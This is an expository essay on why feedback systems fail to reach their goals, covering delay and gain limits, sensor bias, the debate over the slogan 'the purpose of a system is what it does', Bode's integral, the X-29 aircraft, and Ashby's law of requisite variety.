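# Why complex systems fail to reach their goals: cybernetic and systems-theoretic accounts

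## Goals, feedback, delay and structure in cybernetics and systems theory

Cybernetics is the study of how a machine, an animal or an organisation uses information about its own condition to stay near a goal while outside events push it away. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman. Systems theory developed alongside it as a search for principles that apply to systems whatever they are made of. In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) distinguish cybernetics as the more specific study of systems that have goals and some form of control.

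Cybernetics and systems theory both explain failure by looking at the connections within a system, including what it measures, how strongly it reacts and how long its reactions take to show. They apply this explanation to problems for which people usually look for a broken part or a person to blame, such as a factory that swings between shortage and glut, or a school that raises its test scores while its pupils learn no more than before.

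### A shower with a slow pipe

A woman steps into a shower, finds the water too cold and turns the handle. The water takes a few seconds to travel from the valve to the shower head.

The *system* here might be the valve, the pipe, the water and the bather. It could also leave out the bather, treating her as part of the environment, or include the boiler and the neighbours who share it. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, warned against pointing at an object and calling it the system. *Von Foerster's ideas*, a set of notes on Graham Berrisford's site, quotes this warning. For Ashby, a system was a list of variables that an observer picks out, such as the position of the handle and the temperature at the shower head.

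A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates its inflows less its outflows. The hot water in the boiler, a firm's inventory and a country's debt are all stocks. So is the water in the pipe, where the mix the bather set eight seconds ago is on its way to her whatever she does now. The corrections she has made but not yet felt are the *supply line*.

*Feedback* exists where an effect acts back on its own cause. The temperature moves the bather's hand, and her hand changes the temperature. *Negative feedback* acts against a deviation, as when cold water makes her turn towards hot. *Positive feedback* enlarges a deviation. If a plumber has crossed the hot and cold pipes, the bather feels cold water, turns towards the red mark, gets colder water and turns further. In Heylighen and Joslyn's rule, each link gets a plus if its two quantities rise and fall together and a minus if one rises as the other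 falls, and multiplying the signs round the loop gives the sign of the feedback. In a normal shower, warmer water makes her turn less towards hot (minus), and turning towards hot warms the water (plus), so the product is negative. Crossing the pipes makes the second link negative too, so the product becomes positive, although the valve works and the bather behaves as sensibly as before. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here. Positive feedback also drives growth, as in an epidemic, and stops when it has used up whatever it depends on.

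Negative feedback can shrink a deviation or enlarge it, depending on how strongly the loop responds. In Heylighen and Joslyn's simplest formula, each deviation is *k* times the one before, with *k* below zero for negative feedback. If *k* is −0.5, an error of 8 degrees becomes 4 degrees in the opposite direction, then 2 in the original direction. If *k* is −1.5, the same error becomes 12 degrees in the opposite direction, then 18 in the original direction. A loop's *gain* is how strongly it responds to a given deviation, and its *delay* is the time between a change in the system and the effect of the response to it.

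Gain and delay together can keep a system swinging around its goal. Suppose a bather wants her shower at 38 °C and the water is at 28. Every few seconds she feels the water and turns the handle enough to eventually close the whole gap she feels, which is a gain of one. If each turn takes effect before her next check, one turn is enough. If the pipe is longer, so that she always feels the result of the turn before last, she overshoots. She feels 28 and turns up by ten degrees, then feels 28 again and turns up by another ten. At the next check she feels 38 and leaves the handle alone, but water at 48 is already in the pipe. When it arrives she turns down by ten, feels 48 again and turns down by another ten. Two checks later the water is back at 28, and the cycle repeats every six checks for as long as she keeps correcting this way. If she corrects only half of the gap each time, the temperature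 rises to 40.5 degrees, dips a little below 38 and then settles at 38.

*Structure* is the pattern of these connections: which quantity acts on which, in what direction, how strongly and after what delay. It also includes what the *regulator* measures. The regulator is the part that acts to keep a variable within bounds, here the bather. The run that never settles fails because of its structure, since her skin, her arithmetic and the handle all work perfectly.

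She can also control the temperature without feedback. A tank that mixes the water before it reaches her would soften sudden changes, which Heylighen and Joslyn call buffering, but it could not keep the water hotter or colder than the average of what flows in. Or she might hear a neighbour's toilet flush and turn the handle before the cold arrives. This is feedforward. It depends on guessing right, and without feedback to correct them, errors accumulate. Feedback always comes late because it can act only after an error has occurred.

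### From governors to firms

Engineers met this problem long before it had a general theory. Steam engines carried governors, devices that closed the throttle as the engine sped up, and some of these engines "hunted", racing and slowing without settling. In *On Governors* (1868), James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations of motion for engine and governor together and asked what would follow a small disturbance. The disturbance could die away or grow, either steadily or in swings, depending on the roots of a single equation whose coefficients came from the whole machine. A sound engine and a sound governor could therefore be unstable when joined. Physiologists were finding similar loops in the body, and *Some commentary on Ashby’s cybernetics* traces the idea that these loops keep the body's vital quantities within critical limits to Claude Bernard in the nineteenth century and Walter Cannon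 in the 1920s.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, extended the idea of regulation to purpose. It proposed that purposeful behaviour is directed at a final condition and corrected on the way by signals from that condition, a process called negative feedback. A torpedo that homes on its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose in building it. The paper also described patients with damage to the cerebellum who try to lift a glass of water to the mouth and swing it more and more wildly until it spills, and compared this to a machine whose feedback lacks damping. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) widened the argument to control and communication in animals and machines generally. It drew on wartime work on gun-aiming and servomechanisms (motors that correct their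 own position by feedback) and on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Ashby supplied much of the theory of regulators, including a law that the number of different responses a regulator has limits what it can achieve.

Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built servomechanisms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, moved to its management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric asked him why their appliance plants ran extra shifts in some years and laid off much of the workforce a few years later. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and ordering rules by hand and found that they could produce these swings, usually attributed to the business cycle, even when customers' orders held steady. His method of simulating stocks, flows, feedback and delay became *system dynamics*.

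### Four things that people call a system's goal

The 1943 definition works for a torpedo, which has one target, but the field has struggled ever since to apply it to a hotel or a ministry, which seems to have several goals at once, depending on whom one asks. For example, a hotel might fit its showers with thermostatic valves and promise its guests comfortable hot water.

The promise is the *stated goal*, what the designers, owners or operators say the system is for. The *set point* is the value that a feedback loop actually steers its measurement towards, say 38 degrees at a sensor inside the valve. A safety inspector cares only that the temperature stays within a range, perhaps 35 to 43 degrees. Heylighen and Joslyn describe goals of this kind as a set of acceptable states. Their example is human body temperature, which has to stay within roughly 35 to 40 degrees for the person to live.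 A guest who gets lukewarm water all week may conclude that the shower is there to save the hotel fuel, because that is the end its behaviour appears to serve.

Whether the system has failed depends on which goal is used to judge it. Suppose the pipe loses six degrees between the sensor and the guest. The loop holds its measurement at 38 degrees, so it meets its set point, but the guest gets water at 32 degrees, which breaks the hotel's promise and falls outside the inspector's range. If the water instead wanders between 36 and 40 degrees, the loop fails to hold its set point, but the water stays within the inspector's range. If it swings between 28 and 48 degrees, it may still average 38 over the morning, and a manager who reads only averages will report success.

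Failure is nearly impossible under the last sense. The guest inferred the goal from the behaviour, so the behaviour fits it. Only a break in the pattern, such as a day of scalding water, could count as failure, and even then the guest might revise his theory instead.

Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish a system with a goal from a marble in a bowl. The marble resembles such a system because it returns to the bottom when nudged, but it does no work to get there. A system with a goal has to act to hold a state it would otherwise lose. A steady outcome is therefore poor evidence of a set point, and identifying one requires disturbing the system and seeing what it resists.

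### The dispute over Beer's phrase

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied cybernetics to running companies. In his paper on the *Viable System Model* he named Salvador Allende's Chile, in 1971–73, as the largest application of his approach. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does, which later users shortened to POSIWID. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*, quotes the line that leads up to it: "A good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Purpose in this sense is something an observer attributes to the system. Beer gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts from garage to garage while he waited for a repair. The company might have seen a system for tying up little capital, but to Beer, the customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He made no claim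 about what anyone at the company secretly wanted. In a 2001 address at Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called the phrase a bald fact and a better place to start than good intentions or moral judgement. Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* takes him to be correcting the habit of looking behind every system for a designer's aim.

Others have used the phrase to say nearly the reverse, as a claim about designers. *Systems* (2024), an essay on Anil Dash's site, advises readers to start by assuming that a system's results are exactly what people designed it to produce.

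Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked this sort of use in April 2025. He applied the phrase to ordinary cases. A cancer hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients, the Ukrainian army is stuck in a long stalemate, and New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, yet nobody thinks that these are their purposes. Cancer is hard to cure, the Russians also want to win, and the exhaust is a side effect. He added that every war that does not end in stalemate has a loser, so the phrase would imply that half of the armies in such wars exist to lose. When he searched for the phrase on X, he found that people who applied it to anything specific nearly always chose the effect they most disliked and accused somebody of planning it.

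His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, contains a stronger argument, based on prediction. If the hospital is offered a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it will eventually take it, but its administrators would think it insane to bring the cure rate back down from 70 per cent to 66. "As many cures as possible" therefore predicts what the hospital does, and "two-thirds" does not. But a cybernetician would look for a set point in the same way, by disturbing the system and watching which deviations it opposes. Nothing in the hospital holds the rate at two-thirds, just as the marble does not hold itself at the bottom of the bowl. Alexander's example defeats the phrase if "what it does" means average output, but supports the 1943 paper if it means how the system responds to a disturbance.

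*Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, by Aashish Reddy, defends the phrase as a rule of thumb with limits. Reddy argues that goals belong to individuals, who have mental states, while purposes belong to systems. He notes that an institution's founders, current leaders and staff may all want different things, and argues that the institution's purpose is not an average of their wishes. He would infer a system's purpose from its results when a different arrangement would produce different results, as in a civil service that praises innovation but rewards caution. He would not do so when the task itself limits the results, as with cancer. Alexander had already answered the civil-service case. He wrote that we can say in ordinary English that the goal is rapid change and that perverse incentives prevent it, without giving "purpose" a different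 meaning from "goal".

Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of the commenters Astral Codex Ten quotes, suggested asking whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could, as the hospital would. Alexander liked the test but found a gap in it. A charity's donors and board might gladly stop paying its chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive might not, so the test gives no single answer for the whole system. He conceded more to Donella Meadows, a systems theorist who held that one deduces purposes from behaviour and not from rhetoric or stated goals. He agreed that this makes sense for a system that nobody designed and that has no people in it. *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025), posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, offered a rival slogan that bases the test on incentives instead of results. The slogan suits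 offices better than machines, since, as a reader commented under the post, nobody rewards a car.

Much of this dispute is about which of the four senses the word "purpose" should have, and it becomes less contentious once each sense has its own name. The remaining question is whether a persistent bad result shows that somebody wants it. By itself it does not, because hard problems, opponents and side effects can also produce persistent bad results, as can a feedback loop with too much gain and too long a delay.

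### Failure without a faulty part

Alexander's own account of homelessness in San Francisco illustrates this. Some groups there build shelters, while others defend homeless people against being forced into them. Each group does what it says it does, and the results largely cancel out. He offers this as a reason to stop talking about the purpose of "the system", and he is probably right about that, but his alternative explanation is about how the parts act on one another.

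He also gives examples in which the fault lay in the people and changing them fixed it. British intelligence did badly against the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s partly because some of its staff were Soviet spies, and it did better once they were replaced. Apple recovered after Steve Jobs came back. A structural failure, by contrast, should return when new people take over the same arrangement, and should shrink when the same people work with a shorter delay, a lower gain or a better measurement.

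Cybernetics and systems theory base their account of failure on the claim that a system's structure can cause it even when every part works and everyone means well. The shower example proves that this is possible, but it doesn't show how often structure is to blame in firms, cities, airliners and software.

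## Mathematical results: what delay and faulty measurement do to a feedback loop

The bather whose water swung forever between 28 and 48 degrees had a gain that was too high for the delay in her pipe. For simple loops, mathematicians have worked out how high the gain can safely be at each delay, and what changes when the deviation also grows by itself. They have also worked out how a loop responds to a faulty reading and what trade-offs come with suppressing a disturbance. These theorems apply to any loop that meets their assumptions, so most of the difficulty in applying them to firms and governments is finding out whether the assumptions hold.

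### Corrections that arrive late

Write x(t) for the deviation from the goal at step t, and suppose that a regulator removes a fraction k of the deviation reported d steps ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With k = 1 and no delay, the regulator removes the whole deviation in one step. With one step of delay, the same rule turns a deviation that has been holding at 1 into the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1. This matches the earlier shower example, measured in units of ten degrees. With one step of delay and any k above a quarter, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √k. They shrink by about 30 per cent a step at k = 0.5, and grow by about 10 per cent a step at k = 1.2, or about 70 per cent over each full cycle.

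Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, established the exact limit for any delay, as *Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) records. The deviation dies away only if k is positive and below

2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

This result comes from finding a swing that the rule can sustain at constant size. In a regular swing, the deviation changes fastest as it passes through zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. The regulator pushes hardest d steps after the peak, when the report of the peak arrives. For the swing to continue unchanged, these two moments must coincide. The delay, plus half a step for the gap between readings, must therefore equal a quarter of a cycle, so the cycle lasts 4d + 2 steps. A swing of size 1 with this cycle length changes by at most 2·sin(π/(4d+2)) in one step, and this is the value of k that sustains it.

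| Delay d (steps) | Highest k that allows a return without swings | k at which swings stop dying away | Length of the cycle at that limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.28 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.15 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 122 |

If reports and corrections together take 30 days, a manager who closes a tenth of the reported gap each day will make the swings grow. That rate, though it sounds cautious, is about twice the limit for a 30-day delay. At the limit, a full cycle takes four months, long enough for people to blame the swings on the season or the economy.

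The same thing happens when the regulator acts continuously. If it removes the deviation at a rate of k per day, based on the deviation τ days ago, the outcome now depends only on the product k·τ. If the deviation shrinks smoothly at some rate r, the old reading is always e^(rτ) times the present deviation, so r must equal k·e^(rτ). Some r satisfies this only if k·τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the deviation swings back and forth. The swings die away if k·τ is below π/2, about 1.57, and grow if it is above. At π/2, each cycle lasts four times the delay.

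*A global stability criterion for scalar functional differential equations* states the π/2 threshold and adds a result by the mathematician Anatoly Myshkis for delays that vary over time. With such delays, stability is guaranteed only up to 3/2, and this limit cannot be raised because stability fails for some pattern of varying delays at any higher value. The limit is less than 5 per cent below π/2, so an irregular delay lowers the safe gain only slightly if the longest delay stays the same.

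### Deviations that grow by themselves

So far the deviation has stayed constant until somebody corrected it. Some deviations grow on their own, such as an epidemic or the tilt of a falling stick. Suppose a deviation x grows at rate a while the regulator removes it at rate k, again using a reading from τ days ago. Its rate of change is a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ).

The gain k now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If k is below a, the deviation outgrows the corrections, and if k is too high, the loop overshoots further each time. A longer delay reduces the upper limit but leaves the lower limit at a. At the upper limit the loop oscillates steadily at a frequency ω, which requires a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Together these give tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ). The left side is greater than 1 for any angle ωτ between zero and a quarter-turn, so aτ must be less than 1, and once the delay reaches 1/a,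 proportional correction fails at any gain.

If the deviation doubles every 10 days, a is about 0.069 per day and the limit on the delay is about 14 days. The range of workable gains narrows well before the delay reaches that limit. With a delay of 7 days, the regulator can remove between 7 and 18 per cent of the deviation a day. With a delay of 13 days, it has to remove between 6.9 and 8.1 per cent, and few institutions could be that precise. The step-by-step rule has a similar limit. Čermák gives a theorem by the mathematician S. A. Kuruklis, under which proportional correction with a delay of d steps can work only if the deviation grows by less than 1/d per step. A deviation that doubles in 10 days grows by 7.2 per cent a day, so correction can work with a delay of 13 days but not 14.

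Epidemic control in early 2020 was a loop of this kind. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. In these countries, newly reported cases peaked 9 to 12 days after a lockdown, because it took time for people to fall ill, get tested and receive results. Just before the full lockdowns, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days. By the 1/a rule, proportional correction would have needed delays of at most 6 to 8 days. The rule is only a rough guide here, since Casella's model also includes an incubation period.

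He added a conventional safety margin to the condition for stability, because nobody knew how far a given restriction would cut infections. With this margin, the total delay has to be less than about a quarter of the doubling time. On his figures, a government could then steer the epidemic along a chosen path only while each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise this limit to about 1.2.

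Governments could still suppress the epidemic with restrictions strong enough to make it shrink. Such a policy doesn't need precise adjustment, but because of the delay, active cases kept rising after the lockdowns. Casella calculated that they peaked at about eight times their level at lockdown in Italy and ten times in France. A lockdown imposed when hospitals are already half full would therefore come far too late to keep them from overflowing.

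### What prediction adds

The proportional rule does not use the supply line. If the bather had remembered her first turn of ten degrees, she would have left the handle alone at the second check, and the water would have arrived at 38 degrees. A regulator that includes the delay in its model and records its own corrections can calculate what the deviation will be when a new correction takes effect, and correct that deviation instead of the current one. If its model is exact, the delay still postpones the result but no longer limits the gain. Experiments such as the beer game, in which players order stock that arrives weeks later, test whether people do this.

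Prediction is much less reliable when the deviation grows by itself. With a doubling time of 10 days and a delay of 30 days, the forecast has to multiply today's reading by eight, which also multiplies any error in it by eight. A mistake about the growth rate also compounds. If the true doubling time is 9 days, the deviation grows tenfold during the delay, and the forecast is a fifth too low.

Better design cannot remove this sensitivity to noise. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that when a person balances a stick on their palm, any linear rule the brain follows will amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least e^(pτ), where p is the rate at which the untouched stick falls away from upright and τ is the person's delay. With the paper's typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this lower bound is about 2.6 for a stick with an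 effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for 25 centimetres, because a shorter stick falls faster. A reader can check this with an extendable pointer, which becomes harder to balance as it gets shorter.

Prediction also requires knowing the delay. In *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) consider a single linear controller that has to work at every delay from zero up to some maximum. Earlier work had shown that this maximum is at most 2/a for a system with one mode growing at rate a, and that a controller can get arbitrarily close to this limit for the simplest such systems. The limit is twice that for proportional correction, or about 29 days for a deviation that doubles every 10 days. Ringh and his colleagues could give only bounds for more complicated systems, and they call the general problem unsolved.

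### Why a loop controls its reading

The worked example assumed that the regulator's reports were late but correct. Suppose instead that the sensor adds a constant error n, so that the regulator acts on x + n. The loop can come to rest only when the correction is zero, which requires x + n = 0, so the true deviation is then −n. The gain and the delay determine whether the loop settles and how fast, but not where it settles.

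In that example corrections accumulate, because a turn of the handle stays in place until the next turn. Many regulators work differently and apply a correction only for as long as the reading is off. Let D be the deviation that outside disturbances would cause without a regulator, and let G be the gain. The correction is G·(x + n), so x = D − G·(x + n), which gives

x = D/(1+G) − n·G/(1+G)

As G rises, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches −n. The loop removes the disturbance but replaces it with the sensor's full error.

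In the hotel shower, the water loses six degrees in the pipe between the sensor and the guest, so the sensor reads six degrees above what the guest gets, and n is 6. Suppose that on a cold morning the guest's water would be ten degrees too cold without regulation.

| Gain G | Deviation left by the cold inlet | Deviation caused by the sensor | Total at the guest | Deviation on the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
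| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| 1 | −5 | −3 | −8 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −4.8 | −6.8 | −0.8 |
| 9 | −1 | −5.4 | −6.4 | −0.4 |
| 99 | −0.1 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −0.04 |

A hotel engineer who looks only at the sensor sees a four-degree error almost disappear. The regulator does help the guest somewhat, because the disturbance was larger than the sensor's error. With no disturbance, the same regulator would make the guest's water nearly six degrees colder than if it were left alone. Neither a higher gain nor a longer record from the same sensor can help, because the regulator receives only the sum x + n and cannot separate x from n. It needs a second measurement with a different error, such as a complaint from the guest.

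Engineers call the factor 1/(1+G) the *sensitivity*, S, and the factor G/(1+G) the *complementary sensitivity*, T. The two always add up to one. Automatic Control LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019) points out that S and T therefore cannot both be close to zero at the same frequency. Typical disturbances are slow and much sensor noise is fast, so designers use a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones. This does not reduce the effect of a constant sensor bias, which has zero frequency, where the gain is highest. An organisation that manages by performance targets faces the same problem, and its staff may also be able to change the measurement error, n.

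Choosing a better measurement can also mean accepting a longer delay. In *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022) compared two signals a government can use to adjust restrictions during an epidemic. The rate of new infections is an early signal, but contact tracing captures it badly. The number of people in hospital is easy to count but responds late. They found that using either signal can make the feedback loop unstable.

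### Bode's integral and the X-29

The sensitivity S depends on how fast a disturbance rises and falls. In the worked example with k = 0.5 and one step of delay, the loop settles after a single shock. If a disturbance rises and falls over sixty steps, the loop reduces it to about a fifth of its size, so someone who judged the regulator only by its response to slow changes would think it excellent. If the disturbance rises and falls over six steps, the loop doubles it, because each correction arrives just in time to add to the next swing.

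Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, showed that all feedback loops of a broad class make trades like this one. Plot the natural logarithm of S against frequency, so that the curve lies below zero wherever the loop suppresses disturbances and above zero wherever it amplifies them. If everything in the loop is stable by itself, the area below the line equals the area above it:

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0

If something in the loop grows by itself, the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of the growth rates, so amplification always exceeds suppression. Both results hold for every linear controller that stabilises the loop, provided neither the controller nor the thing it controls responds to arbitrarily fast signals. Engineers often call this the waterbed effect, because lowering the curve in one place raises it somewhere else.

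*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, compares a control engineer to someone digging a ditch, because feedback moves the dirt but never gets rid of any. Stein argued that a designer can't spread the dirt over the infinite range of high frequencies in a layer too thin to matter, since the hardware would have to respond in a precisely known way at every one of them. Real hardware doesn't, because structures bend and computers sample too slowly above a certain frequency, which he called the *available bandwidth*. All the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

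His main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which its designers had made unstable for the sake of efficiency at supersonic speed. At some subsonic speeds its nose diverged at a rate of 6 per second, doubling any error in pitch in about an eighth of a second. Its sensors and hydraulics were fast enough, but the flexing of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein wanted suppression up to 3 radians per second and spread the cost as evenly as he could over the rest. Bode's integral then makes the smallest possible amplification

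e^((6π + 3)/40)

which is a little over 1.7. Without the instability it would be less than 1.1.

Military rules required the X-29's control loop to have a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Stein's best design reached 35 degrees. Several teams searched for an acceptable controller with automated design tools and learned only late in the project, after heated arguments, that none existed. The aircraft flew on a waiver and completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein recommended that future aircraft have an available bandwidth at least ten times their rate of divergence. The X-29's was less than seven times its rate of divergence.

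Stein also warned that a regulator can stabilise an unstable system only near its goal. Every valve and control surface has a maximum travel and a maximum speed, so a large enough disturbance will exceed what it can correct. In his simulation of the X-29, small commands produced ordinary responses, larger ones made the controls move at full speed, and slightly larger ones still made the aircraft diverge. A JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed in 1989 after unstable oscillations in which its controls reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

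Stein interpreted the Chernobyl accident of 1986 in the same way. At low power the reactor had a positive feedback loop, in which more steam strengthened the reaction and a stronger reaction made more steam. In the final seconds the automatic controls drove in their rods at full speed, but on his account they were too weak and too slow for how fast power was rising. He based this on another expert's seminar, three years after the accident, and called his interpretation very simplified. It fits the general point about limits on control, but it does not adequately explain why the reactor exploded.

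### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model instead of adjusting one by hand. In the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) method, the designer supplies a linear model, a description of the random noise, and weights that set the penalties for deviations and control effort. The method returns the controller with the lowest expected total penalty. This controller includes a Kalman filter, which uses the model and the noisy readings to keep a running estimate of the quantities the sensors don't measure directly.

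Engineers already knew that an optimal controller with perfect measurements of the whole system stays stable even if the real actuator has little more than half the strength the designer assumed. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed with a counterexample that no such safety margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter is added to the controller, although many had hoped for one.

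Doyle used a small unstable system with two variables and let the real actuator be slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumed. With the noise and the weight on deviations both set to one, an actuator about 6 per cent too strong makes the optimal loop unstable. With both set to 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. Raising these two numbers can make the margin for error arbitrarily small, yet many engineers at the time raised them because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors. He added that systems that are stable without a controller can have the same problem.

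The result means that an optimal LQG controller may be robust or fragile, so the designer has to check each case. The controller is optimal for the model, and the filter relies on that model to estimate unmeasured states, much as a predictive regulator relies on its model to compensate for delay. Doyle suggested that making the filter slightly worse than optimal could recover some stability margin.

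### From linear loops to social systems

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the loop's gain and delay stay constant and that the loop is *linear*, meaning that doubling a deviation doubles the response. No firm or ministry is linear over its whole range. A factory's output cannot fall below zero, for example, so swings that would grow forever in the equation stop growing when they reach a physical limit. In practice, an unstable loop often appears as a regular cycle.

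The thresholds still apply in at least some nonlinear systems. Bartha, Garab and Krisztin (2012), in *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map*, studied a model of an animal population in which crowding reduces reproduction one generation later. Near the steady population level, the model reduces to the worked example with d = 1, so small deviations die away only if the gain is below 1. They proved, partly by computer, that under this condition the population returns to its steady level from any positive starting point. The question remained open for longer delays in the same model. In a related model with a delay of three steps or more, another mathematician had already found a case where small deviations die away but some large ones do not. A system that is stable near its goal may therefore fail to recover from a large shock, even without Stein's limits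 on travel and speed.

The theorems about the limits of control cover only linear controllers, and Casella acknowledged that no theorem extends his limit to every possible policy. A government can, for example, switch abruptly between strict and loose rules or isolate particular cities. Regulators can also revise their own gain as they learn, which makes them adaptive controllers that the theorems don't cover.

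In social systems the larger uncertainty is about the equation itself. An engineer can measure an aircraft's rate of divergence in flight, but the gain of a purchasing department depends on what its staff believe about future demand, and they may change their ordering rule as soon as someone points out the cycle. Investigators can still use the theorems to check whether delay is a plausible cause, because near the threshold a loop with a single delay oscillates with a period of about four times that delay. If a firm's orders take three months to arrive, delayed correction could plausibly explain a cycle of about a year in its stock, but a weekly cycle has some other cause.

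## Mathematical results: the limits of regulators and of large connected systems

The limits on gain and delay apply to a regulator that has a suitable correction available. A regulator can also fail because it has too few different corrections, or because it lacks the information to choose the right one. Ashby turned this idea into a theorem in the 1950s. Adding parts to a regulator gives it more corrections, but the parts also act on one another, and too many connections can make the whole system unstable.

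### Too few responses

Suppose the hotel fits its shower with an electric heater with three settings, which warm the water by 0, 2 or 4 degrees. Without the heater, the water comes out 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 degrees below the promised 38, depending on the weather. The table gives the deviation from 38 degrees for each combination of heater setting and unheated water temperature.

| Shortfall without the heater | Setting 0 | Setting 2 | Setting 4 |
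|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| 8 | −8 | −6 | −4 |
| 10 | −10 | −8 | −6 |

A caretaker who knows the shortfall can bring the water to exactly 38 degrees on the three mildest mornings, but no setting will achieve that on the other three.

The six entries in each column all differ, because when the heater stays on one setting, every difference in the supply reaches the guest. A given deviation can therefore occur only once per column, so with three settings, at most three mornings can end in the same deviation. Six mornings must end in at least 6/3 = 2 different deviations, whatever rule the caretaker follows. With two settings there would be at least three different deviations, and with one setting there would be six.

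Ashby used *variety* for the number of distinguishable states and called this result the *law of requisite variety*. If no column repeats an outcome, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances divided by the variety of the responses. With variety measured as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the six mornings have a variety of 2.58 and the three settings have a variety of 1.58. The difference is one bit, which corresponds to two outcomes.

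The law limits how constant the outcomes can be, but constant outcomes are not necessarily good. Only one rule in this table achieves the minimum of two different outcomes. Under that rule, the caretaker uses settings 0, 2 and 4 on the three mild mornings and again on the three cold ones, so the water is 6 degrees too cold on each cold morning. A sensible caretaker would run the heater at full power on the cold mornings and accept deviations of −2, −4 and −6, which makes four different outcomes in all.

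The requirement is lower if something else absorbs part of the disturbance. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound falls by a further log k. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to nearly nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who must answer each thrust with the right parry. A tolerant goal also lowers the requirement. The safety inspector who accepts anything from 35 to 43 degrees would pass the sensible caretaker on four mornings out of six.

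### Responses that the regulator cannot use

Counting the settings on the heater overstates what it can do if the caretaker can't tell one morning from another. A second form of the law allows for this. It replaces the counts with Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy H, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state has occurred. Let I be the information that the regulator's responses carry about the disturbance, in bits. Knowing the response can only reduce the average uncertainty about the outcome. If each response, taken alone, leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance, then

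H(outcome) ≥ H(outcome, given the response) ≥ H(disturbance, given the response) = H(disturbance) − I

A caretaker who changes the setting at random uses all three settings, but I is zero and the law allows no reduction. Suppose instead that all six mornings are equally likely and his thermometer can only distinguish the three mild ones from the three cold ones. I is then at most one bit, so at least three different outcomes must remain, although in this table he can't do better than four.

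Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, call the two quantities *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, and *effective variety*, which is what it will do given its sensing and decision rules. A heater configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, however strong its heater. Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, which fits the entropy form, where the number of settings only puts an upper limit on I. They also describe a trade-off in delegation. A delivery company that restricts its drivers' discretion to keep them to its goals reduces the range of problems they can deal with.

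The engineer Roger Conant and Ashby noted in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that feedback can never remove all the variation in outcomes, because it acts only after an error. Their example of feedforward, which acts before an error occurs, is a cow in a stream of icy air. Its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

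### Is the law a tautology?

Ashby agreed that the law is a statement about tables and does not depend on experiment. He thought it hardly worth stating in simple cases. A photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different exposure obviously needs a camera with twenty settings. He expected the law to be useful in systems too large for intuition. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, so the general can learn less than 6 per cent of the ten million bits he would have to counter. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, a total of only 360,000 bits.

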